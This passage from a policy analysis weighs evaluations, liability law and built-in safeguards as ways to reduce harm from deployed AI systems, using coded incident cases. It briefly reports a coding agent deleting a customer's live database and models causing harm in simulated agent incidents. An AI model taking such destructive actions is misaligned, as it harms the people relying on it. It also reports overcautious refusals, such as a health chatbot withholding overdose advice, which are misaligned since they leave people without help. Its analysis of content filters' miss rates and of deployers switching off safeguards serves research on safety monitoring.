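Raji and colleagues chose these cases because the systems had failed, so the cases don't show how often AI systems fail. The researchers also didn't record what each deployer knew. But their argument changes how to think about tradeoffs, because a system that doesn't work has a benefit (B) close to zero. No deployer that understood this would accept even a small risk that it had to bear itself. In such cases, an honest test of whether the product works may be enough to stop its deployment, without any estimate of the harm.

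What an evaluation measures also matters. Raji and colleagues point out that audits of hiring software concentrate on whether it selects different groups at similar rates, and rarely ask whether it identifies good employees. A program that chose candidates at random would be useless for hiring, but given enough candidates it would usually pass the check on selection rates.

A failed test doesn't always stop a project. New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) piloted facial recognition on drivers crossing a bridge. Raji and colleagues note that the pilot had a reported error rate of 100 per cent and that the programme went ahead anyway. The MTA knew the result, so ignorance of the failure doesn't explain its decision to continue. It may have accepted the expense and the loss of drivers' privacy in the hope of a better version, or it may have been too optimistic about how soon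 one would come.

Continuing after a bad pilot can be reasonable, since pilots are meant to find faults and the engineers may know how to fix them. Using the same system to identify suspects would be much harder to defend. Raji and colleagues describe no injury or false accusation from the MTA's pilot, so it doesn't belong among the coded cases of harm. The pilot does show that an evaluation has little effect if nobody has decided beforehand what result would end the project.

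### Why publicity can change a decision that information cannot

When test results are public rather than internal, customers, investors, journalists and regulators also see them and can make the deployer pay for the harm. This can change the deployer's decision even if it learns nothing new about the danger. In the earlier example with B = 10 million, p = 0.2 and L = 100 million, a deployer that bore 30 per cent of the loss expected to pay 6 million and went ahead. It would stop if publicity raised its share above 50 per cent, or if publicity cost it more than 4 million in sales, because B would then fall below 6 million.

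The best-known example is facial analysis software. In February 2018, an audit called Gender Shades named three companies whose software guessed people's sex from photographs and made most of its mistakes on darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three companies' software on the same photographs in August 2018 and added two more companies.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error in August 2018 |
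|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the audit released new versions within seven months and greatly reduced the gap. Amazon and Kairos, which it didn't name, could have read the same audit, but their error rates were still high. This suggests that being named mattered, as well as the information. The comparison is weak, though, because the earlier error rates of Amazon and Kairos are unknown. The three named companies might also have tuned their software to a test they now knew about. Nor can we tell from the improvement whether they had been unaware of the gap or had tolerated it, since publicity could have worked in either case.

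A study of American mines separates the two effects better. A 2010 law required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety violations and deaths in their financial reports. The government already published the safety records on a website, and the owners had access to their own. Christensen and colleagues (2017) compared mines owned by SEC registrants with other mines. After the law, injuries at the registrants' mines fell by about 13 per cent and safety citations by 11 per cent relative to the other mines. Output per worker also fell, by about 0.9 per cent.

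The figures were already public, so the effect is unlikely to have come from mine operators learning something new. The fall in output suggests that the mines had been saving money by taking risks with safety, and that owners became less willing to do so once investors saw the results. Some of the effect may have come from better knowledge, because head office executives had to sign figures they might never have read before.

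*Whose Risks Count?* cites both studies as reasons to expect that disclosure could reduce AI harm, but AI disclosure differs from mine safety reporting. Mine owners had to report events that inspectors had recorded, while companies' filings about AI mostly describe what might happen. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. New York City's audit law does require publication, but employers found it easy to post nothing.

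Vague warnings might even make a harmful tradeoff more attractive. *Whose Risks Count?* also cites a study that found share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. If investors punish a company less because it had warned that its AI might be flawed, the company bears less of the loss from the incident. For disclosure to have an effect like the one in the mines, companies would have to publish how often their systems had done harm.

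## What liability, penalties and built-in safeguards change

Publicity penalizes a deployer for harm only if customers or investors care enough to act. Courts and regulators can make the deployer pay directly. In the inequality B > s × p × L, liability and fines raise s, the deployer's share of the loss. Model-side safeguards, which a developer builds into a model or service, lower the true probability of harm, whatever the deployer believes that probability to be.

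In the earlier example, the benefit is 10 million and the expected loss is 20 million. Making the deployer bear the whole loss stops a deployer that knows the true probability of harm, but not one that never thought of the harm or badly underestimates it. A safeguard that prevented three-quarters of the harm would cut the total expected loss to 5 million in all three cases.

Liability can still influence a deployer that doesn't know the risk, if it makes ignorance expensive enough that learning about the risk is worthwhile. Whether it does depends on the legal rule.

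### What a victim has to prove

| Rule | What the victim must prove about knowledge | Share of the loss the deployer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A reasonable deployer would have foreseen the harm and guarded against it | All if careless, none if careful |
| Strict liability | Usually nothing, only that the system or a defect in it caused the harm | All, however careful |
| Punitive damages | This deployer knew of the danger or consciously disregarded it | More than all |

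*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economic theory, explains why negligence and strict liability can lead to the same precautions. Suppose a hospital wants to use a triage program that might cause a loss of 100 million, and can have staff check the program's rankings.

| Precaution | Cost | Chance of the loss | Cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20% | 20 |
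| Check a sample | 4 | 8% | 12 |
| Check everything | 13 | 2% | 15 |

Checking a sample is best overall because it has the lowest total cost of precaution and loss, 12 million. Under strict liability the hospital pays for both, so it checks a sample. Under negligence, if the court sets the standard at checking a sample, the hospital can either pay 4 million to check and avoid liability or do nothing and expect to pay 20 million, so it again checks a sample.

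The two rules can lead the hospital to different decisions about whether to use the program at all. If the benefit is 10 million, a careful hospital uses it under negligence because its own cost is only 4 million, although the total cost is 12 million. Under strict liability the hospital would bear the full 12 million, so it doesn't use the program. Shavell describes this as negligence failing to control the level of an activity, and it matters for software that makes millions of decisions with a small risk each time. Negligence also requires a court to work out which precautions were worthwhile, while strict liability requires it to measure only the harm.

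Few victims collect anything. *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* notes that only a small fraction of real medical injuries lead to a paid claim. If one victim in ten collects, s is about 0.1 even under strict liability. Punitive damages can make up the difference, as they could in the Tesla verdict, but courts mainly award them against deployers that accepted a tradeoff and left evidence of it.

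### Rules that reward not testing

Suppose a deployer thinks a system is equally likely to be sound, with a 2 per cent chance of causing a 100 million loss, or faulty, with a 38 per cent chance of causing the same loss. A test costing 0.5 million would show which it is. The benefit of launching is again 10 million. The table gives the deployer's expected gain under three rules, in millions.

| Rule | Launch without testing | Test, and launch only if sound |
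|---|---|---|
| Pay only if it knew the system was faulty | +10 | +4.5 |
| Strict liability | −10 | +3.5 |
| Negligence, where failing to test is itself careless | −10 | +4.5 |

Under the first rule, testing leaves the deployer 5.5 million worse off, because a bad result means giving up a profitable launch. The doctrine of wilful blindness doesn't change this, since it requires the deployer to believe a fault is highly probable, and this deployer thinks the odds are even. Under the other two rules, launching without testing is a bad bet and the test pays for itself. Clatterbuck and colleagues rely on negligence when they argue that developers have a duty to test AI systems extensively before deployment.

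Economists have studied this incentive in general terms. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises two 1992 papers which found that strict liability leads companies to gather the right amount of information. A negligence rule may lead them to gather too little or too much, depending on the rule's details.

Insurance weakens the incentive to test. In the example, an insurer that knew no more than the deployer would charge about 20 million to cover the untested system. After the test it would charge either 2 million or 38 million, depending on the result, so a cautious company might prefer not to test. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that information can therefore have negative value to the company under both strict liability and negligence. An insurer could counter this by refusing to cover untested systems.

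Negligence liability also gives companies a reason to hide what they learn after an accident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that cyber-insurance customers have buried forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of carelessness. Strict liability reduces that motive because victims don't need the findings to win, but it doesn't remove it, because the findings might still support punitive damages. Regulators face a similar conflict when they want companies to report incidents. After studying nine safety-critical industries, Wei and Heim suggest in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) that systems for learning and for punishment be separate, because the prospect of a fine deters voluntary reports.

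Strict liability for every AI system would also have drawbacks. Erdélyi and Erdélyi argue that courts have traditionally reserved it for unusual dangers, and that treating all AI as dangerous would mean losing useful systems along with harmful ones. In the table, the careful deployer's payoff is a million lower under strict liability than under negligence, because even a sound system sometimes does harm. A deployer with a benefit of 1.5 million would launch a sound system under negligence but not under strict liability.

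### Whether liability makes people more careful

The best evidence on the effect of liability comes from American hospitals. Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped patients' damages for pain and suffering. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) compared the change in preventable harm at hospitals in these states with the change in states that had not introduced caps. Some non-fatal adverse events became more common where the caps applied, which suggests that the threat of paying damages had made hospitals more careful.

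It is less clear how the caps had this effect. Sharkey (2005) examined malpractice verdicts from 22 states in 1992, 1996 and 2001 and found that caps had no significant effect on total compensation, perhaps because juries and lawyers shifted claims into categories without a cap. Her data cover only cases that went to trial. Caps might still have discouraged lawyers from taking cases, or made hospitals feel safer from liability than they were.

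Military hospitals provide evidence on the other side. Active-duty patients there cannot sue over negligent treatment, but family members treated at the same hospitals can. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity*, used this difference and the closure of some base hospitals to estimate the effect of immunity, which reduced inpatient spending by about 5 per cent with no measurable harm to patients. Much of the extra care doctors gave because of liability therefore seems to have been wasted, at least in a system with its own means of disciplining them.

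Doctors practise defensive medicine by ordering needless tests or avoiding risky patients. Katz (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, puts its cost at about 2.8 per cent of American health spending. He also reports that doctors overestimate their chance of being sued and that their fear rarely matches the strictness of their state's law. Lorenc, Khouja and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive healthcare practice*, reviewed 17 interview-based studies and found that the practice often came from a diffuse sense of risk. A change in the law may therefore do little to change doctors' perceived s, on which their decisions depend.

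The legal review site Jotwell describes the evidence on liability and road accidents as mixed after nearly a dozen studies. Liability can even increase accidents, as research on small aircraft shows. A 1994 American law ended manufacturers' liability for most small planes more than 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that a plane's chance of an accident fell by about 14 per cent once it passed that age. Owners and pilots apparently took more care when they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer.

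Liability has also driven useful products off the market. Merrell Dow withdrew Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, in 1983 because of lawsuits claiming it caused birth defects. Large studies did not support the claim, and American regulators reapproved the same combination of ingredients in 2013. Cessna stopped making small piston-engined planes in 1986, blaming liability costs, and resumed production only after the 1994 law.

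These results apply only partly to AI. Hospitals record their adverse events, and patients usually know who treated them. A job applicant rejected by software may not know that the employer used it, so s could be close to zero for hiring software under any rule. Patients can do little to prevent surgical errors, but users can prevent some AI harms, as lawyers can by checking citations. For those harms, the aircraft study is a reason not to move the whole loss to the developer. A government department that pays damages from public funds may also respond less to liability than a private hospital would.

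Withdrawal seems realistic for chatbots. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) argues that a developer that can't predict when a system will make false statements about people might build one that says only nice things about them, or nothing at all. Such a system could conceal true information about a sexual predator.

### The law in December 2026

European product liability is about to become much stricter for software. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a manufacturer that still controls the software can also be liable for faulty updates and for missing security updates. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*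 (Nicolas, 2026) notes that consumers can claim for lost data as well.

The directive addresses untested products fairly directly. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though countries may remove this defence. The defence does not depend on what the manufacturer knew, so failing to look for defects does not help it. Courts can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses.

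But the directive leaves out many of the harms and deployers in the documented cases. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that it doesn't cover money lost through an AI agent's mistakes. False welfare debts or a biased hiring score would fall outside it for similar reasons. The directive mainly targets manufacturers, which include a company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand but generally not a hospital that only uses a program. Directives also bind companies only through national laws, and Januschewsky reports that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

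A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who had to prove fault by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a deployer's fault had caused the harm. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament in October called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said that the AI Act was enough. For now, someone harmed by a deployer's carelessness depends on each country's ordinary law.

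The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a serious risk must suspend its use and inform the developer and the authorities. Public bodies and some private companies must also assess the effect on people's rights before they first use such a system. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and using a prohibited system can bring one of up to €35 million or 7 per cent. In each case the limit is the higher of the two figures, or the lower one for small companies.

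Authorities can impose a fine without proving knowledge, but they consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent when they set the amount. Each country decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies, so a government agency like those behind Robodebt or the Dutch benefits scandal might pay nothing.

Most of the deployer duties do not yet apply. They were due in August 2026, but the AI omnibus, a package of amendments, scaled back the Act and delayed a core part of it, Stanciuc reports. In their negotiating positions, Parliament and the member states both proposed 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk uses such as hiring and public benefits. The code of practice for developers of general-purpose models calls for them to name who owns, monitors and oversees each serious risk, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code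 of Practice* (2026). A company that does so will find it harder to claim later that a warning never reached anyone in charge.

The United States has no general federal law on AI liability, and state laws treat knowledge very differently.

| State law | Applies from | Whom it covers | Role of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models | They must publish how they assess catastrophic risk and report serious incidents |
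| California AB 316 | January 2026 | Anyone who made, modified or used an AI system | A defendant cannot argue that the AI acted on its own, but can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable |
| Illinois HB 3773 | January 2026 | Employers | A discriminatory effect is enough |
| Texas HB 149 | January 2026 | Developers and deployers | The state must prove intent to discriminate |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Developers of the most powerful models | They must report serious incidents within 72 hours |

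Employers in Illinois have a reason to test their hiring software, because they can break the law without knowing that the software is biased. Employers in Texas have less reason under the state's AI law, which requires intent, because a biased result alone does not prove it. Texas partly offsets this by giving a defence to companies that discover a violation through their own testing.

Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring deployers to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but legislators postponed its February 2026 start date, and its terms may have changed since. President Trump has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so companies can't be sure any of these rules will last.

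### Testing filters against real incidents

A safeguard can work without a lawsuit or a well-informed deployer. The most common kind for chatbots is a filter, a second program that reads users' messages or the chatbot's replies and blocks harmful ones. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined how many documented failures such filters would have caught. They reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 for which the public record contained all or much of the conversation. They then rewrote each conversation so that the chatbot behaved properly, to measure false alarms on the safe versions.

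They tried ten filters and three general-purpose language models that they had instructed to act as filters. The table shows six of the results.

| System | Harmful conversations flagged (of 68) | Safe conversations flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| GPT-4o, instructed as a filter | 61 | 5 |

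The study's counts are more reliable than its false-positive percentages, which divide false alarms by all alarms instead of by all safe conversations. By those counts, LLM Guard flagged about half of the safe conversations, so few businesses could have used it without changes.

The filters mostly failed because they lacked the necessary information. Many processed one message at a time and missed problems that built up over a conversation. More than a third of the incidents involved false information, and a filter without access to the facts can't detect that an airline's chatbot has invented a discount. GPT-4o did much better, but its instructions listed the study's own categories of harm, which a deployer would have had to think of in advance. Le Jeune and colleagues also warn against treating such a small collection as a benchmark. A flag also doesn't prove that the filter would have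 prevented the harm, because it might come after the damaging reply.

Newer filters score higher on tests with clearer cases. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, and the best detected 93 to 96 per cent of harmful content. However, the tests deliberately excluded borderline cases and did not require filters to check facts, so the results don't show that today's filters would have stopped most of the RealHarm incidents.

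False alarms remain a problem even at low rates. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), a paper by the filter's developers, reports that the filter catches 93.2 per cent of harmful replies when false alarms are limited to 5 per cent of safe items, while the next best model catches 65.7 per cent. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, a million replies would include 1,000 harmful ones. The filter would catch 932 of them and block about 50,000 harmless replies, so about 98 per cent of its alarms would be false.

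Filters are even less suited to agents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers 72 agent incidents that caused real harm, 62 of which involved no attacker. In one, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database. A filter that searches for malicious instructions would have found none, because the agent was doing an ordinary task in a dangerous setting.

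The researchers rebuilt 96 incidents as simulations, each paired where possible with a version that lacked only the suspected hazard. Five current models did the reported harm in 18 to 33 per cent of runs with the hazard and in at most 1 per cent without it. When a simulated user had to confirm risky actions, none of the models did any harm. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence cut harm to 1 run in 40 for one model, but somebody must identify the hazard before writing the warning. *AIR* (2026) automates that step by writing new rules after each incident, so an incident must happen before it can write the first rule. In its tests, incidents involving a coding agent fell from 54 to 6 and then to none over three rounds of similar tasks.

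### What safeguards cost, and who can remove them

Safeguards can reduce the benefit B as well as the risk. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, one model finished 7 of 27 tasks (26%) when the user had to confirm its actions, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without a defence. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that lists of banned words suppress harmless writing by gay people and sex educators. A health chatbot that refuses to discuss overdoses may leave a worried parent without important advice.

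Better engineering can reduce these errors but can't eliminate them for every policy. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a filter on a model able to produce any text can block everything forbidden and allow everything else only if an algorithm can decide whether each text breaks the policy. For some policies, no such algorithm exists. This is a reason not to promise perfect filtering, but the proof doesn't show how often real filters fail, so it isn't a reason to avoid using them.

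A safeguard protects people from an ignorant deployer only while it is on. Uber, for example, had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking in its test cars. Cloud companies let customers adjust some safety filters, and a deployer that downloads a model can remove them altogether. A deployer can also weaken a model's safety training by accident when it trains the model further on its own data.

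Developers could lock the most important protections, but some deployers have good reasons to change them. A police unit studying extremist messages, for example, needs a tool that will read them. A middle course is to require a named person to approve the change and to keep a record. The record would help an investigator show later that the deployer knew what it was giving up. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) goes further for users of AI agents, proposing offences for knowingly bypassing safeguards.

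Many harms don't appear in a model's output. A filter would not flag an estimate of 16 days in a nursing home, because the harm depends on whether staff may depart from the estimate. Likewise, each ShotSpotter alert might be accurate while the number of alerts delays the response to other emergency calls. Preventing such harms requires safeguards in the organisation using the system, such as a rule that no one loses a benefit until a person has checked the case. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) makes a similar point about agents, whose failures also depend on the passwords, tools and authority people give them.

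### When leaving out a safeguard is the tradeoff

A developer deciding on a safeguard faces much the same calculation as a deployer deciding on a launch. Let p₀ be the probability of harm without the safeguard, p₁ the probability with it, and C its cost, including any loss of useful function. The developer gains from adding it when

s × (p₀ − p₁) × L > C

A safeguard that cost 6 million and cut the probability of a 100 million loss from 0.2 to 0.05 would reduce expected harm by 15 million. A developer that bore 30 per cent of the loss would save only 4.5 million and leave the safeguard out, while one that bore half would save 7.5 million and add it. Developers also weigh harm against their own interests when they set a filter's threshold. A company that has read its test results and accepts a 7 per cent miss rate to avoid annoying customers is knowingly making a tradeoff, perhaps a good one,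 on behalf of every deployer that uses its model.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic analyses tend to find developers best placed to prevent harm cheaply, especially when a system acts on its own or the developer knows much more about it than the deployer does. This finding supports holding developers liable for protections they leave out. The argument is weaker when the deployer switched the protection off or when the harm came from a rule about how staff must use the output.

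## The coded cases together, and how the mix changes priorities

Testing, liability and built-in safeguards address different states of deployer knowledge, so the value of each depends on how common those states are. The table lists the fourteen coded cases, with evidence grades in brackets.

| Case | Launch | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Misjudged risk (A) | Accepted tradeoff (A) |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Undetermined | Accepted tradeoff (B) |
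| MiDAS | Undetermined (C) | Undetermined (C) |
| Arkansas home care | Unawareness (B) | Accepted tradeoff (B) |
| Uber's test cars | Misjudged risk (A) | None |
| Tesla's Autopilot | Undetermined | Accepted tradeoff (A, under appeal) |
| Cruise | Undetermined | Accepted tradeoff (B) |
| Rite Aid | Unawareness (B) | Deliberate ignorance (C) |
| nH Predict | Undetermined | Accepted tradeoff (C) |
| GPT-4o, release of May 2024 | Accepted tradeoff (C) | Not coded |
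| GPT-4o, update of April 2025 | Misjudged risk (B) | None |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Accepted tradeoff (B) | Undetermined |
| OpenAI's agent tests | Misjudged risk (B) | Undetermined |
| Anthropic's agent tests | Misjudged risk (B) | Undetermined |

### The tally

There are 14 launch decisions and 11 continuation decisions to count.

| Decisions counted | Unawareness | Misjudged risk | Accepted tradeoff | Undetermined |
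|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, all evidence | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Launch, without grade C | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Continuation, all evidence | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Continuation, without grade C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Continuation, deliberate ignorance counted as acceptance | 0 | 0 | 7 | 4 |

The single unaware continuation is Rite Aid's deliberate ignorance. No launch has that code, so counting it as acceptance changes nothing at launch.

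Most deployers whose state of mind at launch is known had thought of the harm but underestimated or accepted it. Among those who continued after a warning, nearly all whose state of mind is known accepted the harm. The coding rule almost rules out unawareness after a warning, but it doesn't explain why none of these decisions to continue was coded as a misjudgment. These deployers may have understood the warnings, or hindsight may make stubborn optimism look like acceptance.

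The launch figures are fragile too. Three of the five misjudgments rest largely on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own explanations. Without those explanations and the grade C evidence, two launches are unaware, two misjudged, one accepted and nine undetermined, so the accepted share of all 14 could be anywhere from 7 to 71 per cent.

The findings of the first Dutch parliamentary inquiry would justify raising the Dutch continuation code from B to A. The inquiry's report, the House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), found that senior tax officials had accepted checks on whole groups of parents that would also hit innocent ones. They assumed, without measuring, that 20 per cent of the parents had done nothing wrong. In 2015 they listed this "dilemma" as something to raise with politicians, but the item later disappeared from the list. In summer 2019 the responsible minister, Menno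 Snel, learned how many parents were affected and agreed to let compulsory debt collection continue. Parliament made him suspend it that November.

### Why the tally is not an estimate for all AI harm

Most of these cases came to light through scandals, lawsuits or investigations, and none of the deployers is a small business, so the cases are not a random sample. Even in a random sample, finding two accepted tradeoffs among nine known launches would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 3 to 60 per cent.

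Sampling from incident databases would help only partly. Five companies account for 76 per cent of the incidents that *Whose Risks Count?* matched to securities filings. Hoffmann thinks the AI Incident Database probably underrepresents harm from systems that work as intended, because it relies on the press.

The mix may also be changing. In *Whose Risks Count?*, the share of matched incidents involving a type of harm the company never disclosed fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. Disclosure is only a rough guide to awareness, but if large companies are also becoming aware of more kinds of harm, a launch from 2016 is weak evidence about what a company would know when launching a product in 2027.

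### Shares of cases and shares of harm

The tally gives every case the same weight, although Robodebt led to refunds for about 381,000 people and Uber's car killed one. Michigan Public (2022) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused through MiDAS. Arkansas's care programme served about 8,800 people in all, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). In the Netherlands, 44,000 people received compensation, but a newspaper found that at least 20,000 of them were not real victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

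If every person affected counts equally, Robodebt accounts for at least four-fifths of the harm in these four benefit cases, so most of the harm would come from a misjudged launch. But under the Royal Commission's harsher view of one senior official, all of Robodebt's share would move to accepted tradeoffs. Counting people also gives a small wrong debt the same weight as a lost home, and it provides no way to compare debts with deaths.

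Robodebt's harm must also be divided between the decision to launch it and the decision to continue it. According to the Royal Commission's overview in the Tasmanian Times, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people by 27 January 2017, when the errors were already national news. Since 381,000 people later received refunds, this suggests that roughly three-quarters of the victims got their debts after that date. The two figures don't cover exactly the same people, because the first leaves out the early pilots and the second leaves out people who had repaid nothing. Still, most of the harm seems to come from the decision to continue despite the known errors, not from the misjudged launch.

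### The priority calculation

Let u, m and a be the shares of harm that come from unawareness, misjudged risk and accepted tradeoffs. They add up to 1, because the calculation leaves out intended harm. If a measure prevents the fractions e₁, e₂ and e₃ of the harm from each state, its total benefit is

u × e₁ + m × e₂ + a × e₃

No study has measured what fraction of each kind of AI harm evaluations or liability prevent, so the figures here are illustrative assumptions: evaluations prevent 30 per cent of harm from unawareness, 40 per cent from misjudged risk and 5 per cent from accepted tradeoffs, while liability prevents 10, 15 and 40 per cent respectively. The evidence on evaluations and liability supports the direction of these differences but not their size.

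If unawareness causes 30 per cent of harm, m equals 0.7 − a. Evaluations then prevent 0.37 − 0.35a of all harm, and liability prevents 0.135 + 0.25a. The two are equal when a = 0.235 / 0.6, so liability prevents more harm than evaluations once accepted tradeoffs cause more than about 39 per cent of harm.

This break-even point hardly depends on how the remaining harm divides between unawareness and misjudgment. It is 42 per cent if no harm comes from unawareness and 36 per cent if none comes from misjudgment. Anyone choosing between these two measures therefore mainly needs to know the accepted share, which undetermined cases make the hardest to estimate.

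The effect of liability matters more. If it prevented only 20 per cent of accepted harm, the break-even point would rise to 59 per cent. Michigan's experience makes such a low figure plausible. A court approved the MiDAS settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the fully automatic findings ended (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The settlement covered about 3,000 people, fewer than one in ten of those wrongly accused. A 2019 ruling had excluded anyone from whom the state first collected money before 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022).

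Priorities also depend on whether the decision is to launch a system or to keep it running. If the definite codes in the tally reflected real shares of harm, evaluations would prevent 30 per cent of the harm from launches and liability would prevent 19 per cent. For decisions to keep a system running, the figures would be 9 per cent for evaluations and 36 per cent for liability.

### Measures that work only together

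Adding up the benefits of separate measures assumes that they don't affect one another, but they can. The table shows the expected cost, in millions, to a deployer with B = 10 million, L = 100 million and a true p of 0.2, which believes that p is 0.05 and bears 30 per cent of the loss.

| | Bears 30 per cent of the loss | Bears all of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Believes p = 0.05 | 1.5, goes ahead | 5, goes ahead |
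| Believes p = 0.2 | 6, goes ahead | 20, stops |

Better testing alone raises the expected cost to 6 million, and full liability alone raises it to 5 million. Both are below the benefit of 10 million, so neither measure stops the project by itself, but the two together do. A government that tried each measure separately on deployers like this one would wrongly conclude that both were useless.

For other deployers, either measure alone is enough to stop the project, so the second adds nothing.

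Economists have found similar reasons to combine liability with safety regulation, which sets requirements before an accident. Shavell, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares them on four points: whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* concludes that using both is generally better, because regulators lack perfect information and injurers may escape paying. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, show that regulation can correct the shortcomings of negligence liability under uncertainty. These theoretical results don't show how much regulation an AI hiring tool needs.

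Outside reviews also depend on other measures. In April 2017 Australia's Ombudsman reported that Robodebt's rules reflected the law, after officials had given him a false explanation of their earlier legal advice. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful, so a review meant to check it helped prolong it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended legally requiring departments to help with the Ombudsman's investigations.

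### Cost, severity and who can act

A measure that prevents less harm may still deserve funding first if it costs little. Suppose that in a year training costs 1 million and prevents 9 million in harm, while evaluations cost 10 million and prevent 23 million. Training prevents far more harm per million spent, but evaluations have a larger net gain, 13 million against 8 million. With enough money it may make sense to do both, provided they don't just prevent the same harm. The drawbacks of liability include needless caution and the loss of useful products as well as legal fees.

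Liability works less well for the most severe harms. Once a possible loss exceeds a firm's assets, any further increase gives the firm no added reason to be careful, so measures that apply before harm occurs become more important. Money also can't fully compensate for death or serious injury. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that this can justify combining liability with safety regulation when potential victims can change their own exposure to the risk.

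The best measure also depends on who can change the system. In the eight cases involving vehicles, chatbots or agents, the developer could have built a protection into the product or its test environment. Robodebt, MiDAS and the Arkansas program had no language model to filter and needed human review instead. Hoffmann finds that harm has so far had little to do with how capable a model is, so safeguards confined to the most advanced models would miss many of these systems.

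Regulators can put a price on harm to the public that investors would otherwise ignore. *Whose Risks Count?* notes that Britain's Ofcom can fine online services up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, and the European Commission can fine very large platforms up to 6 per cent of turnover. AI safety institutes can test models but can't impose fines.

Such fines have little effect on a welfare agency, but parliament and the finance ministry control its rules and budget. In 2004 the Dutch Council of State recommended a hardship clause to let officials depart from the standard rules in extreme cases. According to *Unprecedented injustice*, the cabinet rejected it because it wanted the benefits service to run like a machine. The service later received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it recouped the money every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits. The Parlementaire enquêtecommissie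 Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening found that such arrangements encouraged officials to look for fraud even where there was none. A budget rule that stopped agencies from relying on recovered money would lower B in the inequality without anyone having to sue.

Sometimes a deployer can't stop using a system without someone else's approval. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that a federal official had told Arkansas it could not let nurses set the hours at their discretion. The state might have sought approval for a more generous formula, but it could not simply return to the old system. This makes the code for Arkansas's decision to keep using the formula less certain.

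### Which measures do well across the range

Because the true mix is unknown, a measure that works fairly well under every plausible mix may be a better choice than one that works very well under some and badly under others. The table keeps unawareness at 30 per cent of harm and varies the share from accepted tradeoffs. The three numbers after each measure are the percentages it prevents of the harm from unawareness, misjudged risk and accepted tradeoffs, in that order. All the figures are illustrative.

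| Measure | Accepted share 10% | Accepted share 40% | Accepted share 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations (30, 40, 5) | 33.5% | 23% | 12.5% |
| Liability (10, 15, 40) | 16% | 23.5% | 31% |
| Half the money on each | 25% | 23% | 22% |
| Safeguards the deployer can't remove (25, 25, 20) | 24.5% | 23% | 21.5% |
| Safeguards the deployer can remove (25, 25, 5) | 23% | 17% | 11% |
| Training (20, 10, 0) | 12% | 9% | 6% |

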